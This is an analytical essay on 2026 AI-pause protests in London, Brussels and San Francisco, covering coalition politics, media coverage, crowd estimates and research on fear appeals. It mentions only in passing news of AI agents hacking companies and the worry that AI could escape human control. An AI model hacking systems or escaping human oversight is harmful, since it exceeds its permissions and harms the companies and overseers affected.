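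The speeches were just as mixed. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. The philosopher Tom Stoneham said companies had asked for 50 gigawatts of electricity to run 140 new British data centres, when the whole country's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons and argued that the history of nuclear weapons shows states can choose to cooperate.

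Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, presented the variety as a strength. Outside DeepMind he told the crowd that they came with different concerns, from safety to labour to art, and had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that nobody had to choose between present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios". That is generous, but Fournes's colleagues do not think that extinction is one of the less likely scenarios.

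The first-time marcher came away doubtful. They liked Fournes's speech and happily chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", but stayed silent for "Stop the slop!" and swore inwardly at "Techbros, back in the basement!" One speaker complained about nuclear power, which the marcher supports. Most of the day felt to them like a general protest against big technology companies, and they decided they might march with PauseAI again, but probably not alongside another group they disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that turnout had grown, that the message had lost little, and that the march was meant for journalists and the general public. Both could be right, because a coalition can gain a hundred people who care about data centres while losing a few who care only about extinction and who may have been willing to volunteer their evenings.

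The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's account shows how the message can change without anyone deciding to change it. During the march, a stranger, a lawyer worried about his own job, asked her what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but found them hard to explain while marching, so she told him about the energy and water that data centres use. She never mentions extinction in her article. She describes a fear of "a loss of control", by which she means systems arriving in schools and workplaces before anyone has asked the public. Stuart Russell used the same phrase in PauseAI's press release for the march, but he meant that AI could escape human control altogether.

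After the march, Assemble, a group that campaigns for people's assemblies, ran one for the marchers in a church hall in Bloomsbury. People sat at about a dozen tables to discuss what worried them and what to do about it, and each table then reported to the room. At the first-time marcher's table, three people feared extinction most and three were more worried about other things. The table's summary put extinction first in a long list, and so did the final summary for the whole room. Another table reported that its members all agreed on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

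The result is odd but predictable, because a group that reports only what everyone accepts will tend to favour small complaints. The assembly was also made up of people who had just been on a march, so it could not represent the public as a randomly chosen citizens' assembly is supposed to. It may have done more good by giving strangers a way to meet and come back.

Miller called the march "a great success of coalition building" and said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had turned out in equal numbers. Another participant, going partly by sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's marchers outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. The difference matters for measuring support for a pause. With 300 marchers, PauseAI's share would be about 150 by Miller's estimate and 75 by the other. One reader of Miller's report thought PauseAI had drawn roughly 75 people on its own in June 2025. It is therefore unclear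 from the headcount whether the group had doubled in eight months or had not grown at all.

### The autumn marches

By the end of the year the two groups were leading separate marches, two weeks apart, along the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. PauseAI's march, on 21 November, kept to the group's own subject. Anadolu Agency reported that protesters' placards called AI the stupidest way to die and said it was not too late to regulate. The march planned for Paris on 14 November had a similarly narrow aim, a treaty between the United States and China.

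Pull the Plug partnered with Extinction Rebellion for its March Against the Machines on 5 December, which had a much longer list of grievances. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* adds strained public services and harm that falls hardest on women, racialised people and trans people to the group's usual complaints, but does not list extinction. People signing up could choose to walk with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, while those marching over extinction risk would have had to select "Other".

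Mills describes giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front, and placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". Many of the marchers had local grievances. Royle (2026) reported in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* that 35 people had come by coach from north Devon, where XLinks wants to build a data centre near Great Torrington. A farmer and councillor among them worried about water after a summer of drought, though XLinks says its cooling system would not drain local supplies. A speaker from east London opposed another data centre, on the site of the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane.

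The Devon campaigners show what a broad coalition can offer. They had already filled public meetings at home, and they have a planning decision to fight that councillors can vote on. PauseAI has no target as local or immediate. But the campaigners could win in Great Torrington and see the same servers built in another county, with no effect on what AI models anyone trains.

The December march was broader than PauseAI's but does not appear to have been larger. Reporters counted hundreds there, and hundreds or about a thousand at PauseAI's. This is only weak evidence that breadth doesn't reliably bring numbers, because PauseAI's march followed an autumn of alarming news about its subject, and some people may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight. Still, fear of extinction alone drew a crowd in London, at least for a few months, which counts against the assumption that a small group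 must dilute its demand to do so.

### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Some people who campaign on present harms have a reason to refuse the alliance altogether. They argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from people being harmed now, and help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. *Nature* made the first argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

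Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic danger, another's covered its present harms and the third's covered its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison.

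Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, participants who read the catastrophic headlines should have rated those harms lower.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
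| The same, on a 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant at the usual 5% level after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction a few would look significant by chance.

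The headlines worked modestly, with an effect of 0.28, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a full point on a five-point scale while nobody else moved. Concern about present harms did not fall in turn, and in the first study it rose. The largest effect in the table, a drop of 0.42, is what the critics would predict, but it narrowly misses significance after the correction. It comes from the second study, where each person rated only one of the statements, which makes the estimates noisier. The drop did not reappear in the third study, where everyone rated all of them. It was probably chance, though one failed replication doesn't rule out a small effect.

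People in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Campaigners against biased algorithms therefore have little reason to fear that a PauseAI placard will make passers-by care less about bias.

But the objection also concerns newsrooms, parliaments and research budgets, where two issues compete for space more than they do in one person's mind. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, so their study cannot show whether extinction warnings displace attention to other harms in those places. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is not equivalent to years of coverage or to a march. They were recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and they answered in 2024, long before the alarms of 2026. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of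 long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Journalists can also do the reverse and use extinction to introduce other subjects. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* opens with Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI because she thinks AI could end humanity within two years. She cries about it a few times a week. A few paragraphs later, with the words "Forget killer robots," the article moves on to redundancies at Microsoft and Barclays.

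### The campaign against genetically modified crops

In the 1990s European protesters helped keep a profitable new technology, genetically modified (GM) crops, out of most of the continent. Its makers, like today's AI companies, had money, political support and a promise of transforming the world. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments imposed their own bans, the big supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products, and by the end of the decade the European Union had stopped approving new GM crops, a halt that lasted several years.

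The protests were often tiny. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, and others stripped naked at the World Food Summit. Both protests got plenty of coverage, as did the handful of people who met Altman in London in 2023. This is encouraging for small groups, such as two dozen people protesting outside OpenAI.

Small protests against GM food had a lot of help from trigger events, the activists' term for events that shock the public and suddenly make an issue urgent. Several happened within a year. The British government linked mad cow disease to human deaths in March 1996, the first shipments of GM crops arrived that year, and scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with GM food, but they made people distrust official reassurances about what scientists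 were doing to animals and food. AI campaigners had nothing comparable in 2023. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the stories of AI agents hacking companies in September 2026 look much more like trigger events, and PauseAI UK's sign-ups jumped within days.

The GM campaigners also had a coalition of farmers, consumer groups, environmentalists and churches, as well as allies in office, including Green parties in several national governments. PauseAI has less political support than its list of signatures suggests. The 63 British politicians who signed its letter were criticising Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, which a politician can do without wanting a pause.

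Sympathisers who study the GM case advise AI protesters to talk less about risk and more about injustice. The sociologist William Gamson argued that abstract reasoning about distant effects rarely moves people to act, even when it convinces them. To get angry, people need someone to blame. GM campaigners could blame Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan", but a sign about a 10% chance of extinction doesn't identify anyone responsible. Protesters could instead point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a warning about the dangers of AI and went on building it, without asking the people they were endangering.

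That is good advice for drawing a crowd, but the February march suggests that following it can put off supporters. The chant that most repelled one marcher who already believed in the cause was "Techbros, back in the basement!", which blames a type of person. PauseAI UK's members argued about the word "techbro" for days afterwards, and those who opposed it seem to have won. PauseAI also treats attacks on character as a breach of nonviolence, and it hopes for whistleblowers from inside the companies. Criticising what executives have done, rather than what sort of people they are, would probably keep most of the benefit of having someone to blame.

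The comparison with GM food is weakest on the points that matter most for a pause. Shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing GM food, whereas many people use AI every day and like it. Campaigners could sway supermarkets by threatening their sales, but AI companies have been willing to lose money for years in the hope of building something far more valuable, so a boycott would put little pressure on them. GM food is also a single case, and people chose to study it because the protesters won. Most scientists regard the approved GM crops as safe to eat, so the campaign's success is evidence that protesters can stop a technology, but not that they were right to stop it.

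Geography also helped the GM campaigners. A government that banned GM maize kept it out of its own fields, even if farmers in Iowa grew it. If Britain alone banned the training of frontier models, the models OpenAI trained in Texas would still affect people in Britain.

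## How a small protest gets into the news

Most of the shoppers who turned against GM food had read about protesters in superhero costumes or seen them on television, and few had met one. Two dozen people protesting outside OpenAI also depend on the news, because hardly anyone they want to reach will be there.

Several people, none of whom works for the organisers, decide what that audience learns about the protest. An editor decides whether to cover the event, and a reporter decides what to describe and whom to quote. Someone then picks a photograph and writes a headline, which may be the only place the slogan appears. Readers have no easy way of knowing what else the protesters said.

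### Which protests editors pick

Newspapers don't record the protests they leave out, so researchers look for them in police files. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., from 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the news on three national television networks. *From the Street to the Screen* (Wouters, 2013) reports that, of 3,065 protests, the local newspaper covered 6.9%, the national newspaper 3.0% and television 2.1%. The television figure amounts to about 64 protests in the two years.

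McCarthy and colleagues found that the best predictors of a protest's coverage were the estimated size of the crowd and whether the protest's subject was already in the news. They use the term "issue attention cycle" for the period in which news organisations keep returning to a subject before they drop it. Television coverage seemed to depend on this cycle more in 1991 than in 1982, but two years are too few to establish a trend.

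Getting noticed is hard in Washington because so many people protest there. Local newspapers reported 46% of the protests in Madison, Wisconsin, in the mid-1990s and 38% of those in Freiburg, Germany, in the 1980s. National papers reported under 5% of the Freiburg protests. A small AI group might therefore get more coverage in a quiet town with a local paper, but the companies it wants to stop are in San Francisco and London.

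In a similar study in Brussels, Wouters compared 4,582 protests in the police archive for 2003 to 2010 with the evening news on the largest public and commercial channels in Flanders, and found that 11% were covered. With other features held at their average, a protest of fewer than 26 people had a 4.3% chance of coverage, compared with 51% for one of more than 5,000.

A small group could improve its odds of coverage by staging a symbolic protest. Wouters counted a protest as symbolic if the organisers had scripted it as theatre, as when farmers pour away milk or Amnesty campaigners dress in the orange overalls of Guantánamo prisoners. Symbolic protests had a 17% chance of coverage, about twelve percentage points more than others, and the benefit was greatest for small crowds. Disruption raised the chance to 21%.

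Theatre did not help a protest make the headlines or get a longer report, however, while size and disruption helped with both. Wouters suspects that journalists feel tricked by a ready-made event and retaliate by giving it less prominence. Another possible explanation is that a good prop gives a camera crew one shot and nothing to follow up. Props also may not be what causes the coverage, because groups that build them may be better at calling newsrooms too.

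The other way to get into the news is to protest when editors already want stories about the subject. Foot wrote in September 2026 that PauseAI UK's warnings had "finally got mainstream media attention" after three years, following stories about AI agents hacking companies. That week in San Francisco, Barmann (2026) announced the coming Stop the AI Race march in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, part of a daily roundup on the local news site SFist, along with news of a wildfire and an orchestra strike. He connected the march to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market flotation, and he used the organisers' photograph.

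KTVU, a local television station, ran a story even though only about two dozen people came. A local station's website has more room for stories than a national evening bulletin in Belgium, so the 4.3% doesn't strictly apply. But the protest would probably have struggled to get the same coverage in a week without AI news. Organisers can prepare for weeks when AI is in the news, even though they can't arrange them.

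### What reporters describe

Researchers who study coverage of demonstrations often find that reporters dwell on what protesters look like and what trouble they cause, and neglect what they want. They call this the protest paradigm. Nieman Lab (2020) described four common ways of framing a protest:

- Riot: violence, or the threat of it, and disruptive behaviour.
- Confrontation: arrests and clashes with police.
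- Spectacle: clothes, signs and displays of emotion.
- Debate: the protesters' demands and grievances.

A lawful AI march gives reporters little material for a riot or a confrontation. Its likelier fate is spectacle.

The Washington researchers then classified 635 reports of protests from the same two years (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues 2001, *From Protest to Agenda-Building*). Of these, 34% were mainly about the event, 24% mainly about the issue, and 41% about both. Arrests and counter-demonstrations drew attention away from the issue. This is bad for protesters, but less so than the theory suggests, since about two-thirds of the reports had at least something on the issue. Only 27% of the reports leaned either way, and most of those favoured the demonstrators, although the researchers had expected a slant towards the authorities.

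Television reports discussed the issue behind a protest more than newspaper reports did, probably because the networks chose protests on subjects they were already following. If so, a protest on a subject already in the news is more likely to get on air, and the reporter has more reason to explain what it is about.

British newspaper coverage has been similarly mixed. Gruber (2022) analysed 27,496 articles about domestic protests from eight national papers over 26 years. Throughout the period, most articles used frames that tend to discredit protesters. A growing number presented protesters as legitimate, and some did both.

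More recently, Dablander, Wimmer and Haslbeck (2025) measured how much of climate protesters' message news coverage included, in *Media coverage of climate activist groups in Germany*. They collected 4,216 online news articles from 2022 and 2023 about either Fridays for Future, which mostly holds lawful marches, or Last Generation, which blocked roads. They had GPT-4 answer questions about each article and checked its answers against those of three people on a sample of 60 articles. Only 18.7% of the articles mentioned any risk of climate change, even though a bare mention of rising temperatures counted as a risk, and 25.9% mentioned a solution.

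The lawful group, Fridays for Future, did much better per article. Reporters mentioned risks in 45.3% of the articles about it and solutions in 49.9%. But 85% of all the articles were about Last Generation, and the shares imply that it still had nearly twice as many articles that mentioned a risk. Fridays for Future got its coverage mainly for its large protests, which PauseAI cannot yet match. A small, lawful group can expect infrequent coverage that treats its subject fairly seriously.

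Coverage was harsher for Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted roads, museums and sport. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that a news database filed articles about the group most often under "Civil Unrest", followed by crime. Over two years, the phrase "eco-zealots" appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group. Yet in July 2023, when activists interrupted Wimbledon and the cricket, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157. Some readers of those articles may not have been looking for climate news.

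Reporters probably explain the reasons for an AI protest more often than these climate studies suggest. German readers already know why someone might march about the climate, so a reporter can leave it out. A reporter covering a march against an AI company needs to explain why people are there, and a fear that everyone will die makes an interesting story. Jiménez-Martínez, Orchard and Herrada (2025) argue more generally that the protest paradigm needs reassessing, partly because its usual frames miss important parts of the coverage. Several of the AI reports below support their argument.

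### A mock trial, a black box and marching robots

Protesters have known for decades how to stage an event for the camera. Wouters retells a case from a 1987 book on journalism, in which an anti-nuclear group chose to protest at a weapons plant on a slow summer day and promised television stations some "violence". One station sent three crews. The group brought a coffin, banners and red paint to stand for blood, and the crews filmed all of it. While editing, one reporter remarked that the item was a prime example of creating the news.

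PauseAI staged a mock trial at its protest outside Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025. The trial suited the complaint because PauseAI was accusing one company of breaking specific promises, as 63 British politicians also did in a letter. PauseAI said Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to test each new model rigorously and to be open about it, including with governments.

In *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* (2025), published in the *Islington Tribune*, Loubser gave the trial a subheading and one sentence. She didn't describe the evidence or report a verdict, and a second heading, "Mock trial", is above a passage about Keir Starmer's AI policy. She did report the accusation, in two sentences. Most of the article is protesters talking about death and jobs. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as "a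 meat packer or a hairdresser". A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company continued to "evolve our model testing and reporting", but didn't say whether it had kept its word.

This coverage is excellent by the standards of the protest paradigm, because it says a lot about the protesters' demands and little about their costumes. It is less clear that the trial led to the coverage, since the *Tribune* had reported on Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller's two-man protest in 2023 and might have sent a reporter anyway.

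PauseAI announced that a large black box would be the "striking visual centrepiece" of its demonstration outside the European Parliament on 23 February 2026. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. The box was meant to symbolise that frontier AI is opaque and beyond control. The group's main demand was that the European Union open negotiations on a treaty to pause frontier development. The group also wanted monitoring of computing power, compulsory safety tests and democratic control.

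A passer-by cannot work out any of these demands by looking at a box. Someone who sees a trial can at least tell that somebody stands accused, but a black cube in a square could be an art installation, and a photograph of it needs a caption to make sense. PauseAI published its explanation before the event, so the explanation is evidence of what the group intended, not of what reporters used.

PauseAI protested in the part of Brussels that Wouters had studied. In his data, theatre raised a protest's chance of reaching the news, while staying in one place and meeting on a weekday lowered it. PauseAI's protest used theatre, but it also stayed in the Place du Luxembourg, for an hour on a Monday afternoon. It followed a conference inside the Parliament, and the square is two minutes' walk from the entrance, so the box may have been meant as much for politicians leaving the building as for television.

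In September 2026 a hostile writer used protest props for a headline. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, wrote about protests in San Francisco, in Bellevue near Seattle, and in Poland for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. The headline does not specify which protest had the robots. Eastman puts the San Francisco march on a Friday, outside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was probably not the rally that KTVU had covered on the Thursday outside the Salesforce conference.

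Matching T-shirts make a small crowd look organised. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and shirts are a cheap way for a small group to show unity. Strangers easily connect robots with AI, but robots suggest machines with bodies, whereas these protesters worry mainly about software. Eastman used the shirts and the robots to make the marchers look silly, under a headline that described their panic as manufactured. Even so, the article's first sentence contains the marchers' demand for an emergency response to the AI race. On the Thursday, Torrez had kept the slogan in a neutral headline but left the demand out of the summary.

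### Counting the crowd

Editors favour large protests, so organisers have a reason to report large numbers. They also have a reason to distrust other people's estimates, because American newspapers that supported a war in their editorials printed lower estimates of anti-war crowds than newspapers that opposed it, according to research from the 1970s.

To estimate the size of a crowd standing still, a counter can divide a photograph into squares, count the people in a few of them and scale up to the whole crowd. This gives the number present at one moment, ideally the peak. An all-day total also includes everyone who left before the photograph or arrived after it. If people come and go at a steady rate, the total is roughly the number present multiplied by the length of the event and divided by the average stay. If 300 people are present at any given time during a five-hour event and each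 stays for three hours, the total is 300 × 5 ÷ 3, or 500.

The hours in that example are invented, but the crowd figures come from the London march of February 2026. Transformer gave a peak of 300 and Pull the Plug gave a total of 500 for the whole day, so both could be right.

The size of the 21 November march is harder to determine. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026), an Albanian-language report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, again put attendance in the hundreds. Mills gave a figure of about 1,000 but did not explain whether it was a peak or an all-day total. The two reports could both be right if, for example, 700 people were at Downing Street and another 300 had dropped out along the way.

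The difference matters most when someone uses the numbers to measure growth. London's AI marches more than tripled in size if they went from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November. But if the November figure is an all-day total, it should be compared with February's 500, and the marches only doubled. Campaigners who want people to believe their numbers could easily publish a photograph with the time and place of the count.

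### One protest in two reports

PauseAI UK demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September 2026. The table compares the group's standing demands, used in place of a press release for the day, with two reports of what was almost certainly the same protest. It uses the opening of Foot's article in a local newspaper and the headline and summary from IBTimes UK, the parts a hurried reader would see.

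| Part of the message | PauseAI UK | Foot | IBTimes UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Advanced AI could kill everyone | Kept: a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade | Kept: a chance above 10% within a decade |
| The demand | No next generation of AI without safety and democratic control | Mostly kept: no next generation, but without the conditions | Changed to stronger safeguards |
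| Who should act | The government | Kept: the government should force technology companies to stop | Only implied by the location |

Both reports put the danger in their headlines: IBTimes UK used "10% Chance of Extinction", and Foot's headline opened with it. But they gave different time frames, "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, and "within a decade", which leaves ten. Either the reporters had different warnings in mind or one of them garbled the warning, and a reader who saw both would reasonably wonder how reliable the number was.

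IBTimes UK reported the demand less faithfully, as a call for stronger safeguards, which could mean no more than better filters on a chatbot. Foot kept the part that matters most to PauseAI, that companies should not develop the next generation of AI at all. He also explained the reason for this demand by quoting Miller, who said that with a pause "we can get things under control".

In November, a quote from a marcher conveyed even more of the demand. A 33-year-old who gave his name as Chris told Anadolu that he wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely. He left out democratic control but included a condition for ending the pause, which Foot's opening had dropped and which would have been hard to fit on a placard. Anadolu also printed his remark that he knew it all sounded very much like science fiction.

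## How people respond to frightening messages and images

Campaigners disagree about how frightening warnings affect people who have never thought about the risks of AI. Some expect fear to make people pay attention, and others expect it to make them avoid the subject. Such a person may see very little of a protest. For example, a commuter who saw IBTimes UK's "10% Chance of Extinction" headline in September 2026 may have read it for five seconds and seen nothing else of the campaign.

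A fear appeal is an attempt to persuade people by describing a threat. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health topics such as smoking, drink-driving, cancer screening and flossing. The standard account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In Witte's model, people first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If either seems low, they lose interest. If both seem high, they become frightened and consider whether anything can be done. This second judgement, of efficacy, covers whether they could take the recommended action and whether it would work. People who think yes to both deal with the danger, for instance by booking a scan. The rest deal with their fear instead, by changing the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated,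 or dismissing the person giving it as a crank.

An extinction warning easily meets the test of severity, since nothing could be more severe than everyone dying, but it is weak on efficacy. A woman who reads that she should have a mammogram can phone a clinic. The commuter who reads an extinction warning can sign a petition, write to her MP or join a march, but she has good reason to doubt that any of these would stop OpenAI. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, a former teacher who now works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes apathy as the enemy in both jobs, including the thought that "there's nothing we can do anyway".

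### Fear appeals about health

The largest test of these ideas is a meta-analysis. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. In each study, one group received a frightening message and a comparison group received a milder one or none. The researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the frightening messages worked, with an effect size of d = 0.29. Here, d is the difference between the average scores of the frightened group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that the average person in the frightened group was closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the messages had no effect.

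| What the message contained or asked for | Average effect (d) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that people can take the action, or that it works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No such statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| High severity and high personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| High personal risk only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| High severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
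| Neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| A one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| A repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals with a statement about efficacy were twice as effective as those without one. Those without one still had a positive effect, which contradicts the claim that fear without a remedy backfires. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse on average.

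Making a message more frightening helps only up to a point. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison between moderate and high levels of fear, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. A placard about the death of everyone on Earth is presumably well above a moderate level of fear already, and its designer would do better to add something other than more fear.

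The rows on severity and personal risk suggest adding a statement of personal risk to extinction warnings. In one study, some women received only the statistic that one woman in fourteen develops breast cancer, while others also received the sentence "You also run that risk!" Like the statistic alone, extinction warnings usually describe what could happen to humanity and leave readers to work out that this includes them and their children. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was unclear (the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.42).

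The evidence on mentioning death is less clear. When researchers measured the response on the same day, messages that used the word had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues report no difference because they count two results as different only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, and these overlap slightly. The gap would probably be significant under a more usual test, but it is one comparison among dozens, and it reversed in the few studies that measured the response between one and fourteen days later.

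These results are an uncertain guide for campaigners, because 202 of the 248 samples concerned health. A frightened smoker who quits benefits whether or not anyone else quits. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, where one person's action does little by itself. Their average effect was 0.24, with an interval that starts just above zero. Comparisons between rows of the table are also weaker evidence than the overall result, because different researchers ran the studies and messages with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in other ways.

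### Fear appeals about the climate

Climate change is a closer match for AI, since no individual can fix either. People who warn that dire messages backfire often cite two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes them.

In Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read an article about global warming. Every version began with the same scientific facts, then ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they had earlier agreed with statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". Feinberg and Willer argue that a message about innocent people suffering threatens the belief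 that the world is fair, and that people find it easier to doubt the message than to give up the belief.

In the second experiment, half of the 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, which was meant to make them think of the world as just. They then watched a video that showed children threatened by global warming. Afterwards, they were more sceptical about global warming than the other volunteers and less willing to change how they lived.

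These results are weak evidence, because experiments with 97 and 45 people can easily produce an effect by chance, and later researchers have often failed to reproduce findings that rely on sentence-unscrambling tasks. The first experiment also can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of offering a remedy, because its two endings differed in both. The students may simply have responded well to the remedy, which would fit the meta-analysis and Feinberg and Willer's own conclusion that fear appeals can backfire "especially when not coupled with a clear solution".

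Willer also co-authored a far larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which compared eleven ways of promoting climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, meant to cause negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, said whether they would share climate information on social media, and had the chance to plant trees. To do so, they had to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. The team paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

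Of the eleven, the gloomy text increased sharing the most, by 12.1% over the control group. The largest average gains in attitudes were much smaller. Belief in climate change rose by at most 2.3%, and writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. But the gloomy text reduced the number of trees people planted. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change.

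Organisers who judge a message by how often people share it could badly misread results like these. The gloomy text made even sceptics more willing to share a post, but less willing to support any policy. Sharing takes one click, which is much less effort than sorting numbers for several minutes. The post they agreed to share was a fact about eating less meat and dairy, so the experiment did not directly test whether frightening posts spread.

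The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may instead have run out of patience. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues still found some of the negative effects, but they also found that several of the other methods increased planting.

The megastudy and the meta-analysis differ on whether fear can backfire, but much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who was frightened and what they were supposed to do. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged over everyone in each sample, without separating people who already believed in the threat from those who didn't. In the megastudy, the gloomy text also did not lower policy support on average. It lowered support only among doubters, and most participants were not doubters, with average belief in climate change at 85.7 out of 100. Feinberg and Willer also found the worst reactions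 in a particular group, but in their study the message reduced belief itself, which the megastudy's gloomy text did not do overall.

If people respond to AI warnings as they do to climate warnings, a frightening placard would mostly energise those who already half agree with it and put off some of those who don't. This is a guess, and the analogy may not hold, because people have argued about climate change for decades and taken sides, whereas many people seeing their first warning about superintelligence have no position to defend.

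### Frightening pictures

Pictures raise a further problem because they cannot state a cause. *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017), a review of research on how people respond to climate pictures, gives the example of a sequence of photographs showing a scientist, a rising graph and a blazing sun. The sequence might suggest that scientists predict hotter weather, which a sentence could explain directly, but a viewer could equally conclude that the scientists are trying to alter the sun. PauseAI's black box outside the European Parliament had the same weakness.

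The research began with *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which gave a warning much like Feinberg and Willer's. Based on one study of climate pictures and one of climate icons, the paper concluded that frightening pictures attract attention but rarely make people feel personally engaged, and that pictures connected with everyday emotions and concerns engage people more.

In later work, O'Neill and others asked people in Britain, the United States and Australia to sort press photographs by how important each made climate change seem and by how able each made them feel to do something about it. Pictures of floods, melting ice and cracked ground made the issue seem important but made people feel helpless. Pictures of solar panels, electric cars and home insulation made people feel able to act but did little to make the issue seem important. Hardly any picture did both. Researchers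 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland got largely the same results.

P. Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman got different results in a 2016 experiment that O'Neill also describes. They showed a large American panel mocked-up news stories with pictures. Pictures of a flood, a smokestack and a climate march had no detectable effect on how important people thought the issue was or how capable they felt of acting on it. A picture of solar panels beside text about possible actions did make people feel more capable. The results probably differ because people who sort dozens of photographs compare them and think hard about each, while a newspaper reader sees one and moves on. The commuter's situation is much closer to the newspaper reader's, so it is safer to expect a single protest photograph to have a small effect.

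Nobody seems to have tested in an experiment how people respond to the robots and skulls that appear in AI stories, or to an AI protest banner. The nearest comparison may be the polar bear, which began as an early sign of a warming climate and became a cliché. People in a three-country survey responded well to a polar bear picture, but small groups who discussed it at length with researchers reacted with cynicism and fatigue. The humanoid robot is already a cliché too, and it is a less accurate symbol than the bear, because melting ice does threaten bears while few AI protesters expect an army of robots.

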